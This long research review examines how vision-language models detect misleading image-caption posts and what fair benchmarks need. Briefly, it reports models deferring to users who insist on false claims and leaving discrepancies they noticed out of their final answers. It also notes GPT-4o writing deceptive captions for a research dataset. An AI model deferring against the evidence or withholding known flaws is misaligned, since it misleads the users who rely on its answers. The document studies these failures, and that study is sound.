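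Deference to the user affects some models and not others. When Lyu and colleagues moved the false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's message, Gemma 4's recovery rate on everyday scenes fell from 84% to 37%, which is consistent with deference. Kimi-VL's rose from 17% to 64%, so it contradicted the user far more often than its own reasoning. GPT-4o's response to plain insistence and the flaws left out of final answers in MMPCBench also point to deference.

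Together, the controls suggest that many models don't routinely check a written claim against the picture, even when they can read both. Weaker perception makes this worse, as does deference in some models.

Better models make fewer of these mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested the newest closed models in these experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 125 questions with captions that a person had written to tempt readers towards a wrong answer. The captions changed 9.1% of Gemini's correct answers and 11.7% of Claude's, compared with an average of 27.4% for the open models. The Gemini and Claude figures each represent only about a dozen questions. The closed models in CLASH, CrossCheck-Bench and ConText-VQA are older, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

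### From visible contradictions to context mismatches

None of these seven studies tests a caption with the wrong date, place or event. A model that succeeds on visible contradictions may still miss these errors. Given the Murmansk photograph and its false caption about 2022, a model can complete the first two of the six steps, but the picture shows no date to compare with the caption's, so even a model with a perfect score in CLASH could accept the caption.

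Some context mismatches do leave a visible clue, such as a Spanish sign near the Chilean bridge. To catch these, a model needs the skills that CLASH tests, but it must also know what the clue implies. This is much harder than comparing "black" with "red", and GPT-5.4-mini did barely better than guessing when Zeng and colleagues tested it on such clues.

If a search finds outside evidence, such as a page that dates the photograph to June 2020, the model can compare that text with the caption. Most of the models Lyu and colleagues tested were far better at comparing two pieces of text than at comparing text with a picture. COVE's success when it had the true context is consistent with this.

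Even after a search finds the right date, a model may fail at either of the last two steps. It may defer to a user who insists on 2022, or mention the discrepancy in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. Telling the model to trust the picture helped in several of these experiments, but it wouldn't settle the date here, because the picture does show a wrecked railway bridge, as the false caption says.

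## When picture and caption agree but imply something false

A model that reliably spots and reports contradictions will still miss a misleading implication, because the picture and caption agree and readers draw the false conclusion themselves. Such posts are not rare. Borenstein and colleagues found that images giving a slanted view of the truth were among the most common types.

### What a post shows, states and implies

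The photograph of bare supermarket shelves, captioned "Bread shelves in Leeds, 7 a.m. today", conveys three things.

| | Content | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | A supermarket's bread shelves are bare | Yes |
| Stated | The shelves are in Leeds, and it is 7 a.m. today | Yes |
| Implied | Leeds is short of bread | No, the shop restocks at eight every day |

The philosopher Paul Grice used the word *implicature* for what a speaker conveys without stating it. In his 1975 account, listeners assume that speakers are trying to cooperate by being truthful, relevant and clear, and by giving as much information as the occasion needs. Someone who sees the bread post may reason that nobody would bother to photograph shelves that are bare every morning, and that a poster who knew about an eight o'clock delivery would have mentioned it. They may then conclude, sensibly but wrongly, that the shelves are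 bare for some unusual reason, most obviously a shortage.

Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature without taking anything back. Adding "There's plenty of bread, the delivery just comes at eight" removes the suggestion of a shortage and leaves the original caption intact. The same words would contradict "Leeds has run out of bread". A poster who only implies a shortage can therefore easily defend the post by saying they never mentioned one.

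Most of the checks described so far would fail to flag the post. A reverse image search would confirm the date and place, and the image-text similarity would be high. A detector built on OmniFake's assumption that images and captions match weakly in deceptive posts would treat the close match as evidence that the post is genuine.

### Finding the claim before checking it

Searching for what the bread caption states would only confirm it. To catch the deception, a checker has to search for a bread shortage in Leeds, which the post never mentions. The checker therefore first has to work out the implied claim and write it as a sentence that can be true or false. Some captions contain no claim. One X post that Borenstein and colleagues cite asks "Are you awake yet?" above a picture offering a mocking "science lesson" about melting icebergs.

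*Multimodal Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking* (Teo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models identify implied claims. Its dataset, MMCE, contains 732 posts, mostly from X and Facebook, each with the claim that professional fact-checkers took from it. One post shows a test kit for both COVID-19 and influenza, with the words "Packaging update". The fact-checkers understood it to claim that COVID-19 is the same as influenza. A model that took the post literally reported only that the packaging had changed.

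That literal answer came from the researchers' own method, MICE, which is meant to recover the poster's intent:

1. An image-recognition service describes the picture, lists the objects in it and copies out any text.
2. A vision-language model describes the poster's purpose and tone, the events the post refers to, and what the picture contributes.
3. The model receives the post, this material and five similar posts with their claims, and writes the claim.

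*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) uses a similar sequence to find harmful messages. It prompts a model to describe the picture and its text, explain what the text implies in that setting, and then give a verdict.

Another AI model scored each claim in MMCE by how closely it matched the fact-checkers' version, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (nearly the same meaning).

| Model | Text only | Text and picture | With five examples | MICE |
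|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.80 | 3.11 | 3.21 | 3.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.85 | 3.14 | 3.24 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.83 | 3.15 | 3.22 | 3.13 |

The picture and the examples each helped every model. MICE's extra analysis gave only Gemini a slight improvement, and it can interfere when a post is straightforward. For example, one post presents a picture as an interview with the chief executive of a Tunisian football club. MICE's analysis omitted the interview and described the picture as showing the executive in a turban, at a desk with a laptop and an assault rifle.

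Teo and colleagues also selected 50 posts in which intent was critical. Four of the researchers, who didn't know which method had produced which claim, gave MICE an average of 3.31 on these posts, compared with 2.60 for Gemini with examples alone. But the team chose the posts to represent the failures that MICE was designed to fix, so the gain shows that the method can work but doesn't show how often a fact-checker would need it.

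Another measure is faithfulness, meaning that the claim must be true if the post is true. On the 50 posts, the AI judge rated 68% of claims fully faithful with examples alone and 48% with MICE, while people's ratings rose from 76% to 81%. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.07 between the AI judge and the people and only 0.14 among the people themselves. Raters may disagree because an implicature never follows strictly from the words, so they have to decide how far beyond the words an ordinary reader would go.

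MMCE tests only part of this skill because Teo and colleagues limited it to out-of-context images. Many of its claims are just statements of what a photograph shows.

Recognising intent can be hard even when the only question is whether a caption is sarcastic. Grice treated irony as a kind of implicature. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) tested whether four small open models could tell sarcasm from an accidental mismatch between picture and caption. Each of 1,000 pictures had a sarcastic caption, a literal one, and one that described a similar picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave sarcastic captions higher sarcasm scores than the others about 90% of the time. But when it had to answer yes or no, it was right about both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption for only 13.4% of the pictures, compared with 25% for random guessing.

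Even the 90% may overstate the model's ability. A text-only classifier reached 99.6% accuracy on these captions, partly because the sarcastic ones came from social media and AI models had written the rest.

### DeceptionDecoded, a test built around intent

In *Seeing Through Deception*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) chose an intent first and then created a post to fit it, so they didn't have to guess what a poster intended. They presented their dataset, DeceptionDecoded, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It has 12,000 image-caption pairs based on 2,000 news items. Each pair comes with the original article as a reference for what happened.

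For each news item, GPT-4o played a news creator who wanted to cause a particular effect, such as political polarization, and had a plan for doing so. It wrote a subtly misleading caption, a significantly misleading one and a faithful one for the original picture. It also described three new pictures, again one of each kind, and an image generator produced them to go with the original caption.

One original photograph shows people laying flowers near the wreckage of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in Ukraine. The subtle caption describes them as "seemingly indifferent", and the significant one describes them as celebrating. Another subtle caption places a pack of wolves in Yellowstone National Park "near popular hiking trails". These captions state the false message outright, so they aren't implicatures in Grice's sense. In most of Wu and colleagues' examples, the caption likewise suits the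 general scene but adds something the article doesn't support.

Three graduate students checked 240 of the altered pairs against the originals. Their majority verdict on whether a pair was misleading matched the intended label for 99.2% of the captions and 89.2% of the pictures. They also found nearly all the captions and 91.7% of the pictures plausible as real news or social media posts.

However, the students disagreed about 36 of the pairs, and 32 of these were subtle distortions. If the sample contained equal numbers of each kind, they disagreed about roughly 40% of the subtle cases. The wolf caption was one of them. Yellowstone is full of popular trails, so it's reasonable to think wolves there might be near one.

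The researchers showed each picture-caption pair and its article to 14 models. The models had to decide whether someone had distorted the pair to mislead readers, whether the picture or the caption was responsible, and how the creator wanted to influence readers. The table shows how often they got the first decision right.

| Model | Subtle captions | Significant captions | Faithful captions | Subtle pictures |
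|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.5% | 94.6% | 78.0% | 56.9% |
| o4-mini | 72.4% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 93.3% | 86.6% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 50.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.8% | 92.1% | 90.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.6% | 82.5% | 94.4% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 27.5% | 58.6% | 97.3% | 21.8% |
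| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 45.9% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 9.1% | 19.4% | 94.7% | 11.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | 5.5% | 6.2% | 96.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.2% | 15.7% | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The six best models detected at least 90% of the significant distortions in captions but missed between a fifth and a third of the subtle ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro detected the most, partly because it flagged captions so readily, including 22% of the faithful ones. The two lowest-ranked models labeled every pair faithful.

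For these scores, the models were asked about inconsistencies, either within the pair or between the pair and the article. When asked instead whether the pair conveyed a biased, controversial or manipulated message, 11 of the 14 models caught fewer subtle captions, and GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 18.8% to 7.3%. This makes more sense if most of the captions contain claims that a model can compare with the article than if they mislead purely by implication.

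Models often misidentified the source of a deception. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 53.3% of the subtly altered pictures, but it identified the picture as the source in only 35.5% of cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro was best at naming the desired influence behind misleading captions, with an F1 score of 75.2. A high score was easier to get because "psychological and emotional manipulation" was a correct answer for 87% of the subtle captions and 96% of the significant ones.

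### How a matching picture can hide a false caption

Wu and colleagues also gave four models only part of the material. The table shows how many of the subtly misleading captions they caught.

| Model | Caption and picture | Caption and article | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 63.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.6% | 53.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6.2% | 35.8% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.6% | 36.8% | 18.8% |

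GPT-4o-mini caught about half as many false captions when it was given the genuine picture along with the caption and article as when it was given only the caption and article. Wu and colleagues suggest that agreement between picture and caption hides the deception from smaller models. Earlier experiments showed text overriding what a model sees, but here a picture apparently made a model overlook a conflict between the caption and the article.

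GPT-4o did better with the picture, so the effect isn't universal. The comparison also includes only misleading captions. If any picture makes GPT-4o-mini less likely to flag a post, its score would fall whether or not the picture matched the caption. Repeating the test with unrelated pictures would help separate these explanations.

Without the article, even GPT-4o caught only about a fifth of the subtle captions and half of the significant ones. These results better indicate what a platform could expect from a model that sees only the post.

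### Tone and hints

DeceptionDecoded's captions imitate the professional tone of news reports. When Wu and colleagues rewrote misleading captions in a sensational style, models detected more of them. Misleading captions are therefore more likely to go undetected when they sound professional, but the rewriting changed more than the tone. One professional caption says that an explosion "raises questions about government transparency", while its sensational version says the explosion caused outrage and demands for accountability. That is a stronger claim, which may also make it easier to reject.

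The researchers then added a hint to the prompt. They told the model either that the item probably contained intentional distortions (the suspicious hint) or that the item came from reputable outlets and was unlikely to contain any (the trusting hint). In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of misleading pairs the model caught, and the second is the share of faithful pairs it accepted.

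| Model | No hint | Suspicious hint | Trusting hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.0% / 86.3% | 84.6% / 72.8% | 43.2% / 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% / 82.3% | 87.6% / 61.1% | 29.3% / 97.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.7% / 86.1% | 88.5% / 58.5% | 49.3% / 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 35.3% / 95.9% | 99.5% / 3.4% | 1.2% / 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.4% / 95.1% | 84.9% / 50.4% | 6.4% / 99.8% |

The suspicious hint made GPT-4o catch more deceptions but also reject many more faithful pairs. The average of its scores on deceptive and faithful pairs fell slightly, from about 77% to 74%. With the trusting hint, the average fell to 63%.

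Qwen2.5-VL-32B flagged nearly everything with one hint and almost nothing with the other, so the hint practically decided its verdict. Some influence is reasonable, because a reputable source is evidence that a post is honest. But a user who asks such a model "What's wrong with this post?" may get a very different answer from one who introduces the same post as BBC news.

### Training on deceptive intent

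Wu and colleagues took the two models that had labeled every pair honest, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and trained them on 6,000 pairs from DeceptionDecoded, without the articles. They then tested both on three other fake-news datasets, using macro-F1 as the score.

| Test | LLaVA before | LLaVA after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 44.4 | 52.4 | 28.0 | 58.7 |
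| Fakeddit | 34.6 | 39.4 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| FakeNewsNet | 43.7 | 65.2 | 44.9 | 68.6 |

Both models improved on every test, but the gains on Fakeddit mean little because both models still scored below random guessing after training. Half of the posts in that sample were fake, so guessing would score about 50.

The larger gains are real, but they don't show that the models learned to recognise intent, because a model that labels nearly every post honest can improve just by labelling more posts misleading. Wu and colleagues compared the trained models only with their untrained versions, so training on 6,000 examples from an ordinary fake-news dataset might have helped as much.

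### Misleading by omission

DeceptionDecoded has other limits. GPT-4o wrote the deceptive captions and planned the deceptive pictures, and people who set out to mislead may use different methods. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4o's large lead over GPT-4o-mini suggests that more capable models may do considerably better.

*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later test by some of the same researchers, uses real news instead of invented deceptions. They collected 6,000 news previews, each with a headline and a picture, to study how a factually correct preview can mislead by leaving something out, which is much closer to the bread shelves example.

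One preview pairs an image of soldiers in Istanbul with a headline about members of the Turkish military standing guard in Taksim Square. Together, they suggest that the army was keeping order. According to the article, the soldiers were part of a failed coup in which more than 265 people died.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe what a reader would conclude from each preview and from the full article. The model labelled a preview misleading if the article overturned the first impression. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the same previews separately and kept only those on which the two models agreed. Three people who checked the 1,000 test previews agreed with 94% of the labels.

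All the tested models received the article. The table compares two sizes of Qwen3-VL, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and a version of the smaller model that Li and colleagues trained to explain what a preview leaves out.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Other previews accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning | 71% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 88% | 84% |
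| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B with reasoning | 76% | 81% |

Reasoning helped the smaller model catch more misleading previews, but it made both sizes more likely to flag harmless ones. The trained model was 86% accurate overall, the same as the far larger Qwen3-VL-235B.

The pictures made little difference to that result. Without them, the trained model caught 82% of the misleading previews and accepted 91% of the others, for about the same overall accuracy. It caught fewer misleading previews than it did with pictures, which is why Li and colleagues conclude that visual cues are essential, but it also raised fewer false alarms. The test mostly measures whether a model can compare a headline with an article.

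The definition of "misleading" is also very broad. One preview that counts as misleading shows Bernie Sanders with a headline about a campaign stop in South Carolina, while the article is about both American parties' anger at Wall Street. Someone who saw only the preview would miss the point of the article but would hardly be deceived. Even on the Taksim Square example, the people who checked it disagreed, because one of them assumed from the start that the soldiers were part of a coup.

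Since speakers can cancel an implicature, a few extra words may be enough to repair a preview. For example, adding "during coup attempt" to the Taksim Square headline would correct the false impression. Li and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the 500 misleading test headlines with at most three additional words, then checked the results with the AI labelling procedure. GPT-5 fixed 78% of the previews when it could rephrase the headline freely and 54% when it had to stay close to the original wording.

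Free rewriting succeeded in 88% of cases when the headline was the main source of the false impression, but in only 46% when the picture was. Replacing the photograph with a generated picture that better suited the article fixed 18 of 20 previews that no new headline had fixed. The researchers don't recommend that newspapers print generated pictures, but an editor could look for a more representative photograph in the archive.

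## What a fair test of a vision-language model needs

Li and colleagues trained a model to spot misleading news previews, and it was about as accurate without the pictures as with them. Models can similarly earn many of the high scores in this field without comparing the picture with the caption. Test designers can rule out most of the other explanations for a high score in advance.

### Six requirements

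Each requirement in the table guards against an error that has distorted results on misleading pairs.

| Requirement | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Run the same model on the image alone, the text alone and both | Crediting a model for comparing the two when one gave the answer away |
| Use pairs that differ only in how picture and caption relate | Rewarding clues such as punctuation or writing style |
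| Score visible contradictions, context mismatches and misleading implications separately | Taking skill at spotting a wrong colour for skill at spotting a wrong date |
| Score true and false posts separately | Mistaking constant suspicion or constant trust for judgement |
| State the evidence budget | Mistaking a better search for a better model |
| Give credit for justified abstention | Rewarding guesses when the evidence can't settle the question |

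The first requirement specifies the same model because two models usually differ in more than whether they receive pictures. In *VLDBench*, Raza, Vayani and colleagues (2025) tested models on news articles with pictures and concluded that vision-language models generally detect disinformation better than text-only ones. Their best model, Llama 3.2 Vision, was 74.8% accurate, compared with 70.3% for a text-only Llama 3.2. But the vision model has 11 billion parameters and the text-only one has 1 billion, so the gap may have nothing to do with pictures. Qwen2-VL did slightly worse than the text-only Qwen2 (67.3% against 69.9%). Running Llama 3.2 Vision with and without the pictures would have shown more clearly whether they helped.

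Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison in *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Their dataset, X-POSE, contains 5,704 posts from X, with labels based on Community Notes. Their detector compares the picture, the text and excerpts from web articles. Its macro-F1 score was 63.1 with all three and 57.6 without the pictures, so the pictures helped.

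### Scoring pairs instead of posts

Suppose a test shows each photograph once with a true caption and once with a false one. A model that always answers "consistent" gets every false caption wrong, so it scores 50% if each caption is scored separately and 0% if a photograph counts only when the model judges both captions correctly. Random guessing scores 50% and 25%, respectively.

Paired scoring also exposes milder forms of the same habit. A model that accepts all 500 true captions and catches 300 of the 500 false ones is 80% accurate, but its paired score is 60%. The paired score cannot exceed the model's accuracy on the kind of post it handles worse.

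A text-only model could still do well on this test if the false captions were easy to recognise, so the captions need balancing as well. The photographs of the Murmansk and Chilean bridges make a balanced group of four posts when each is shown once with its own caption and once with the other's. A model that sees only the picture or only the caption gets half of them right. If the group counts as correct only when all four verdicts are right, such a model scores 0%, and random guessing scores about 6%.

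Such groups can also include false captions, if each is true of another picture. "This railway bridge in the Kursk region collapsed in May 2022" is false of the Murmansk photograph but would be true of a photograph of the Kursk bridge. Including that second photograph would avoid the problem in VERITE, where each false caption appears only in a misleading pair.

### From a balanced test to a real feed

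Half the posts in a balanced test are misleading, but on most platforms the share is probably far smaller. Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts are misleading, and a detector catches 90% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 10% of the honest posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 misleading posts | 18 | 2 |
| 980 honest posts | 98 | 882 |

Only 18 of the 116 posts the detector flags, about 16%, are misleading. On a balanced test, 90% of its flags would be correct. Catching all 20 misleading posts would raise the share of correct flags from 16% to only 17%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to about 65%. A single accuracy figure doesn't show the false-alarm rate, which matters most here.

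Two models can have similar average accuracy but make opposite errors. In the EviScene experiments, models judged whether the situation in a picture was factual, without a caption. Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy of 62.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 60.0% for GLM-4.6V. But Gemini recognised 96.5% of the false pictures and only 28.7% of the true ones, while GLM recognised 24.4% of the false pictures and 95.5% of the true ones. If those rates held for the 1,000 posts above, Gemini would flag about 718 posts, 19 of them misleading, and GLM would flag about 49, five of them misleading.

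### Evidence budgets and abstention

An evidence budget should specify how many searches a system may run, how much text it may read, and which websites and publication dates it may use. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from the model or from the search.

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which this problem arose. Teams judged claims that came with pictures, and could use a ready-made collection of web pages, their own searches, or both. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Drchal, 2026) describes a system that made one query to a multimodal model per claim and one reverse image search per picture. It came third with 34.7%, while the winning team, HUMANE, scored 54.6%. HUMANE's system generated questions and answers in several rounds. It also downloaded pages again where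 the organisers' copies were empty or useless, which added 24.4% more text about the claims and 15.7% more about the pictures. Because the two teams also used different models, we can't attribute the 20-point gap to any one of these choices.

A fair test also needs to account for when the retrieved articles were published. In X-POSE, about half the articles the search returned had appeared after the post. When Papadopoulos and colleagues allowed only earlier articles, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 57.2 to 54.2, while GPT-5 Mini's stayed at 56.4.

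Sometimes the permitted evidence is not enough for a verdict, and a test that demands one anyway rewards lucky guesses. SAFE-MR showed that abstaining can greatly reduce errors. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule that encourages caution. A system rates each claim from −1 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable), with 0 for "not enough information", and its penalty is the squared distance from the correct rating. If the correct rating is 1, the penalty is 0 for answering 1, 1 for answering 0, and 4 for answering −1.

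Suppose a model is 80% sure that a claim is acceptable and the correct rating is either 1 or −1. The expected penalties are:

- for answering 1: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.80
- for answering 0: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.00
- for answering 0.6: 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 2.56 = 0.64

The best answer is always 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the claim is acceptable, so a model does best by reporting its real uncertainty. On claims from early 2026, without search, Gemini 3 Flash put 81.4% in the right one of three categories and Claude Opus 4.6 put 62.2%. Claude still had the lower average penalty (0.45 against 0.63), presumably because it hedged more when unsure.

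This scoring rewards caution without checking whether the evidence justifies it. AVerImaTeC comes closer to checking this because one of its labels is "not enough evidence". The competing systems did very badly on the 21 or so test claims with this label. HUMANE got none of them right, and the organisers' simple baseline, which came last overall, did best with 19%. A stricter test could include each post twice, once with the page that shows it is misleading and once without it. The right answer would be "misleading" the first time and "can't tell" the second.

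### Four tests in use

*MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of fakes of the four tests. It contains 3,300 true pairs, 3,300 with false text, 1,100 with false pictures and 3,300 mismatched pairs. The mismatched group includes retrieved news pictures from NewsCLIPpings and everyday photographs whose captions have an edited detail. Because this group mixes context mismatches with visible contradictions, a single score for it doesn't show which kind a model can catch.

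The boundaries between the four classes are also hard to guess. When 80 people sorted samples of the pairs, they chose the right class only 37.9% of the time. *Verification-Notebook Learning for Source-Aware Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of a picture captioned "Black Canary is real". GPT-4o recognised that Black Canary is fictional but called the pair mismatched, whereas the official label is false text. Explaining the classes and telling GPT-4o what to check raised its macro-F1 from 45.2 to 63.4. The wording of the prompt, like the hints that swayed models on DeceptionDecoded, can matter more than the choice of model.

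Tan then had GPT-4o write itself a short notebook of rules based on 700 labelled examples. With the notebook and Wikipedia extracts, the model scored 73.2 on a sample of 2,000 test pairs. Some of that gain probably came from learning how the designers assign labels, which wouldn't help with posts from elsewhere.

| Test | Size | Sources | Labels | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 11,000 pairs | Earlier datasets and AI-generated material | True, false text, false picture, mismatch | 73.2 macro-F1 |
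| VLDBench | 31,339 articles with pictures | 58 news outlets | Disinformation likely or unlikely | 74.8% accuracy |
| AVerImaTeC | 1,297 claims with pictures | Fact-checking articles | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting or cherry-picked | 54.6% correct with adequate evidence |
| VeriTaS | 25,000 claims, many with pictures or videos | 104 fact-checking organisations, in 54 languages | Ratings from −1 to 1 | Average penalty of 0.18 |

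VLDBench is the largest, but its labels are the least convincing. GPT-4o classified each article three times as likely or unlikely to contain disinformation, and 22 experts reviewed its labels and reasons. The final labels mark 57.1% of the articles as likely disinformation, a surprisingly high share for a collection that includes the *Financial Times*, CNN and the *New York Times*. The labels are based on reading the article and picture, not on investigating the events, so a model's agreement with them may only show that it classifies articles as GPT-4o does. The 74.8% also comes from a small open model that is now old.

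AVerImaTeC takes its claims from published fact checks, so most of them are false. A system that called every test claim "refuted" would get 78.1% of the verdicts right. Cao and colleagues prevent this shortcut by counting a verdict only if the system also retrieves adequate evidence.

Fact-checkers publish very few articles about true claims, so Rothermel and colleagues had AI models correct false ones to give VeriTaS equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable claims. They kept the original pictures, which produces the kind of pair a fair test needs, one picture with two captions. But each corrected claim replaces the false one in the dataset, so models are never tested on both. Including both would allow paired scoring with little extra work.

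The researchers report results for unacceptable and acceptable claims separately, which reveals a serious flaw in one system. Loki, a fact-checking program, had an average penalty of 0.08 on unacceptable claims and 3.20 on acceptable ones when it used Claude Opus 4.6, so it evidently rejected nearly everything. Claude Opus 4.6 with an ordinary search tool had penalties of 0.20 and 0.16, and the best overall average. Newer models may well do better.

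The next table compares the tests' published designs and main results with the six requirements.

| Requirement | MMFakeBench | VLDBench | AVerImaTeC | VeriTaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model with one half removed | No | No, different models | No | No |
| Pairs that differ only in the relation | No | No | No | No |
| Separate scores for the three relations | Partly, one score for all mismatches | No | No | Partly, separate ratings for wrong context and missing context |
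| Separate scores for true and false posts | Yes | Partly, precision and recall | Yes | Yes |
| Stated evidence budget | No | Yes, no search | Partly, limits on evidence but not on searches | Partly, a date limit |
| Credit for justified abstention | No | No | Yes | Partly, credit for any caution |

AVerImaTeC and VeriTaS come closest, but neither meets the two requirements that would show whether a model compares the picture with the caption.

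X-POSE avoids one of the shortcuts that inflated earlier scores. The small network of similarity scores that did so well on NewsCLIPpings had a macro-F1 of only 53.4 on X-POSE. Nine general-purpose models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 54 and 61 even with the evidence excerpts. Label errors explain part of these low scores. For example, one post labelled as misinformation is a joke about a president behind bulletproof glass, "It looks like they froze him in an ice cube", and only 3.6% of raters found its note helpful. Most models did better on posts where at least 90% of raters approved of the note.

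### Why the events must be new

If a model can reject false captions from memory, its score is little evidence of how it would handle a post that nobody has checked yet. New models are usually trained on more of the web than earlier ones, so a test that doesn't change becomes less informative every year.

VeriTaS deals with this by adding 1,000 claims each quarter, and its designers have promised to continue until the end of 2028. They also tested models without search on claims from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The average penalty rose from roughly 0.6 on claims before the cutoff to above 0.8 on claims after it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Always answering 0 would give a penalty of at most 1, so the models had little useful knowledge of the newer claims.

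A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a claim is new to a model, as He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, found with 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. They looked for claims that a model could check from memory:

1. The model writes a fact-checking article about the claim without searching.
2. GPT-4o mini lists the evidence in that article and in the real fact check.
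3. A program matches the two lists item by item and calculates how well the model's evidence covers the real evidence.

He and colleagues used three measures of similarity and flagged a claim as potentially contaminated if it exceeded the threshold on all three. The share of claims flagged ranged from 17.1% for GPT-5.2 to 29.3% for Qwen3.5-122B. One flagged claim, that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028, was new, but a model could refute it with two old facts, his birth in 2006 and the minimum age of 30 for senators.

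When the models could search the web, all six scored higher on their flagged claims than on the rest. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, with a macro-F1 of 61.2 against 49.9. Memory may not explain all of the difference, because a claim that rests on well-known facts is probably also easier to check by searching. He and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on the flagged claims and GPT-5.2 on the rest, but each model had its own set of flagged claims, so these rankings don't compare the models on the same claims. On 154 claims that were unflagged for every model, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, at 55.9.

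Results on AVerImaTeC seem to show the opposite. HUMANE was right on 16 of the 22 test claims from after January 2025 (73%), compared with 53% of the older ones. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find. With only 22 newer claims, chance is also a plausible explanation.

In a context mismatch, a new post may use an old photograph. A model might usefully recognise the photograph if it is famous, but this ability won't help with an obscure picture from a local website. A test should therefore report results separately for pictures that the model can place without a search and those it can't.

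### Does a correct verdict show understanding?

A model could reject the Murmansk post because it believes that someone edited the photograph. Its verdict would be right and its explanation wrong. To detect this, a test needs a record of what is wrong with each post, what the correct detail is, and which source establishes it. For the caption that places the collapse in 2022, the scoring could work like this:

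| Model's explanation | Right verdict | Identifies the wrong detail | Gives the correct detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture is edited | Yes | No | No |
| The picture is older than 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The picture dates from June 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A fourth column could record whether the model cites a page that supports the date. The same method works for a wrong place or person.

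Wang and colleagues scored explanations similarly. For each picture, a grading model used private reference material to check whether the verdict was right and whether the explanation adequately supported the fact that decided the case. For the picture of the museum's opening, general facts about the museum weren't enough.

The two kinds of score differed widely. Judging from the picture alone, Claude Opus 4.8 had a balanced accuracy of 72.2%, but it gave a correct verdict with sufficient grounds for only 6.8% of the pictures. Search and other tools raised Qwen3.5-397B's balanced accuracy only from 68.7% to 71.7%, but they raised its share of correct, well-grounded verdicts from 6.7% to 43.3%. A test that counted only verdicts would have missed most of that improvement. The pictures had no captions, however, so the study doesn't show how well models explain an error in a caption.

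AVerImaTeC scores the evidence instead of the explanation. A verdict counts if the system's evidence covers at least 30% of what human annotators collected. Test claims have about three pieces of reference evidence on average, so matching one is often enough.

An AI model, Gemma 3, scores how well the submitted evidence matches the reference evidence, and its scores are questionable. When people rated the same coverage, two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.50, while Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with the human ratings. For HUMANE's evidence, Gemma's correlation with the human ratings was 0.06, apparently because HUMANE submitted only text and some of the reference evidence includes pictures. Ranking the teams by the human ratings gave largely the same order, so the competition's ranking is more reliable than its individual scores.

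Even a correct explanation may not be the real basis for a model's verdict. The *Mirage* experiments showed that models can reason fluently about pictures they never received. One way to check is to change the detail the model flagged as wrong. If it flagged the date, correcting the date should remove the flag, while rewording the rest of the caption should make no difference.

### Three meanings of "deception"

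These tests measure whether a model can spot a deceptive post. People may also want to know whether the model declines to help make such a post, or whether it is honest with its own users, but a high score on one of these three doesn't imply a high score on the others.

Refusal needs its own test because a model that can recognise misleading captions may still agree to write them. GPT-4o wrote the misleading captions for DeceptionDecoded, although it could recognise most of them when it had the original articles. Complying was arguably right in that case, since the request served research.

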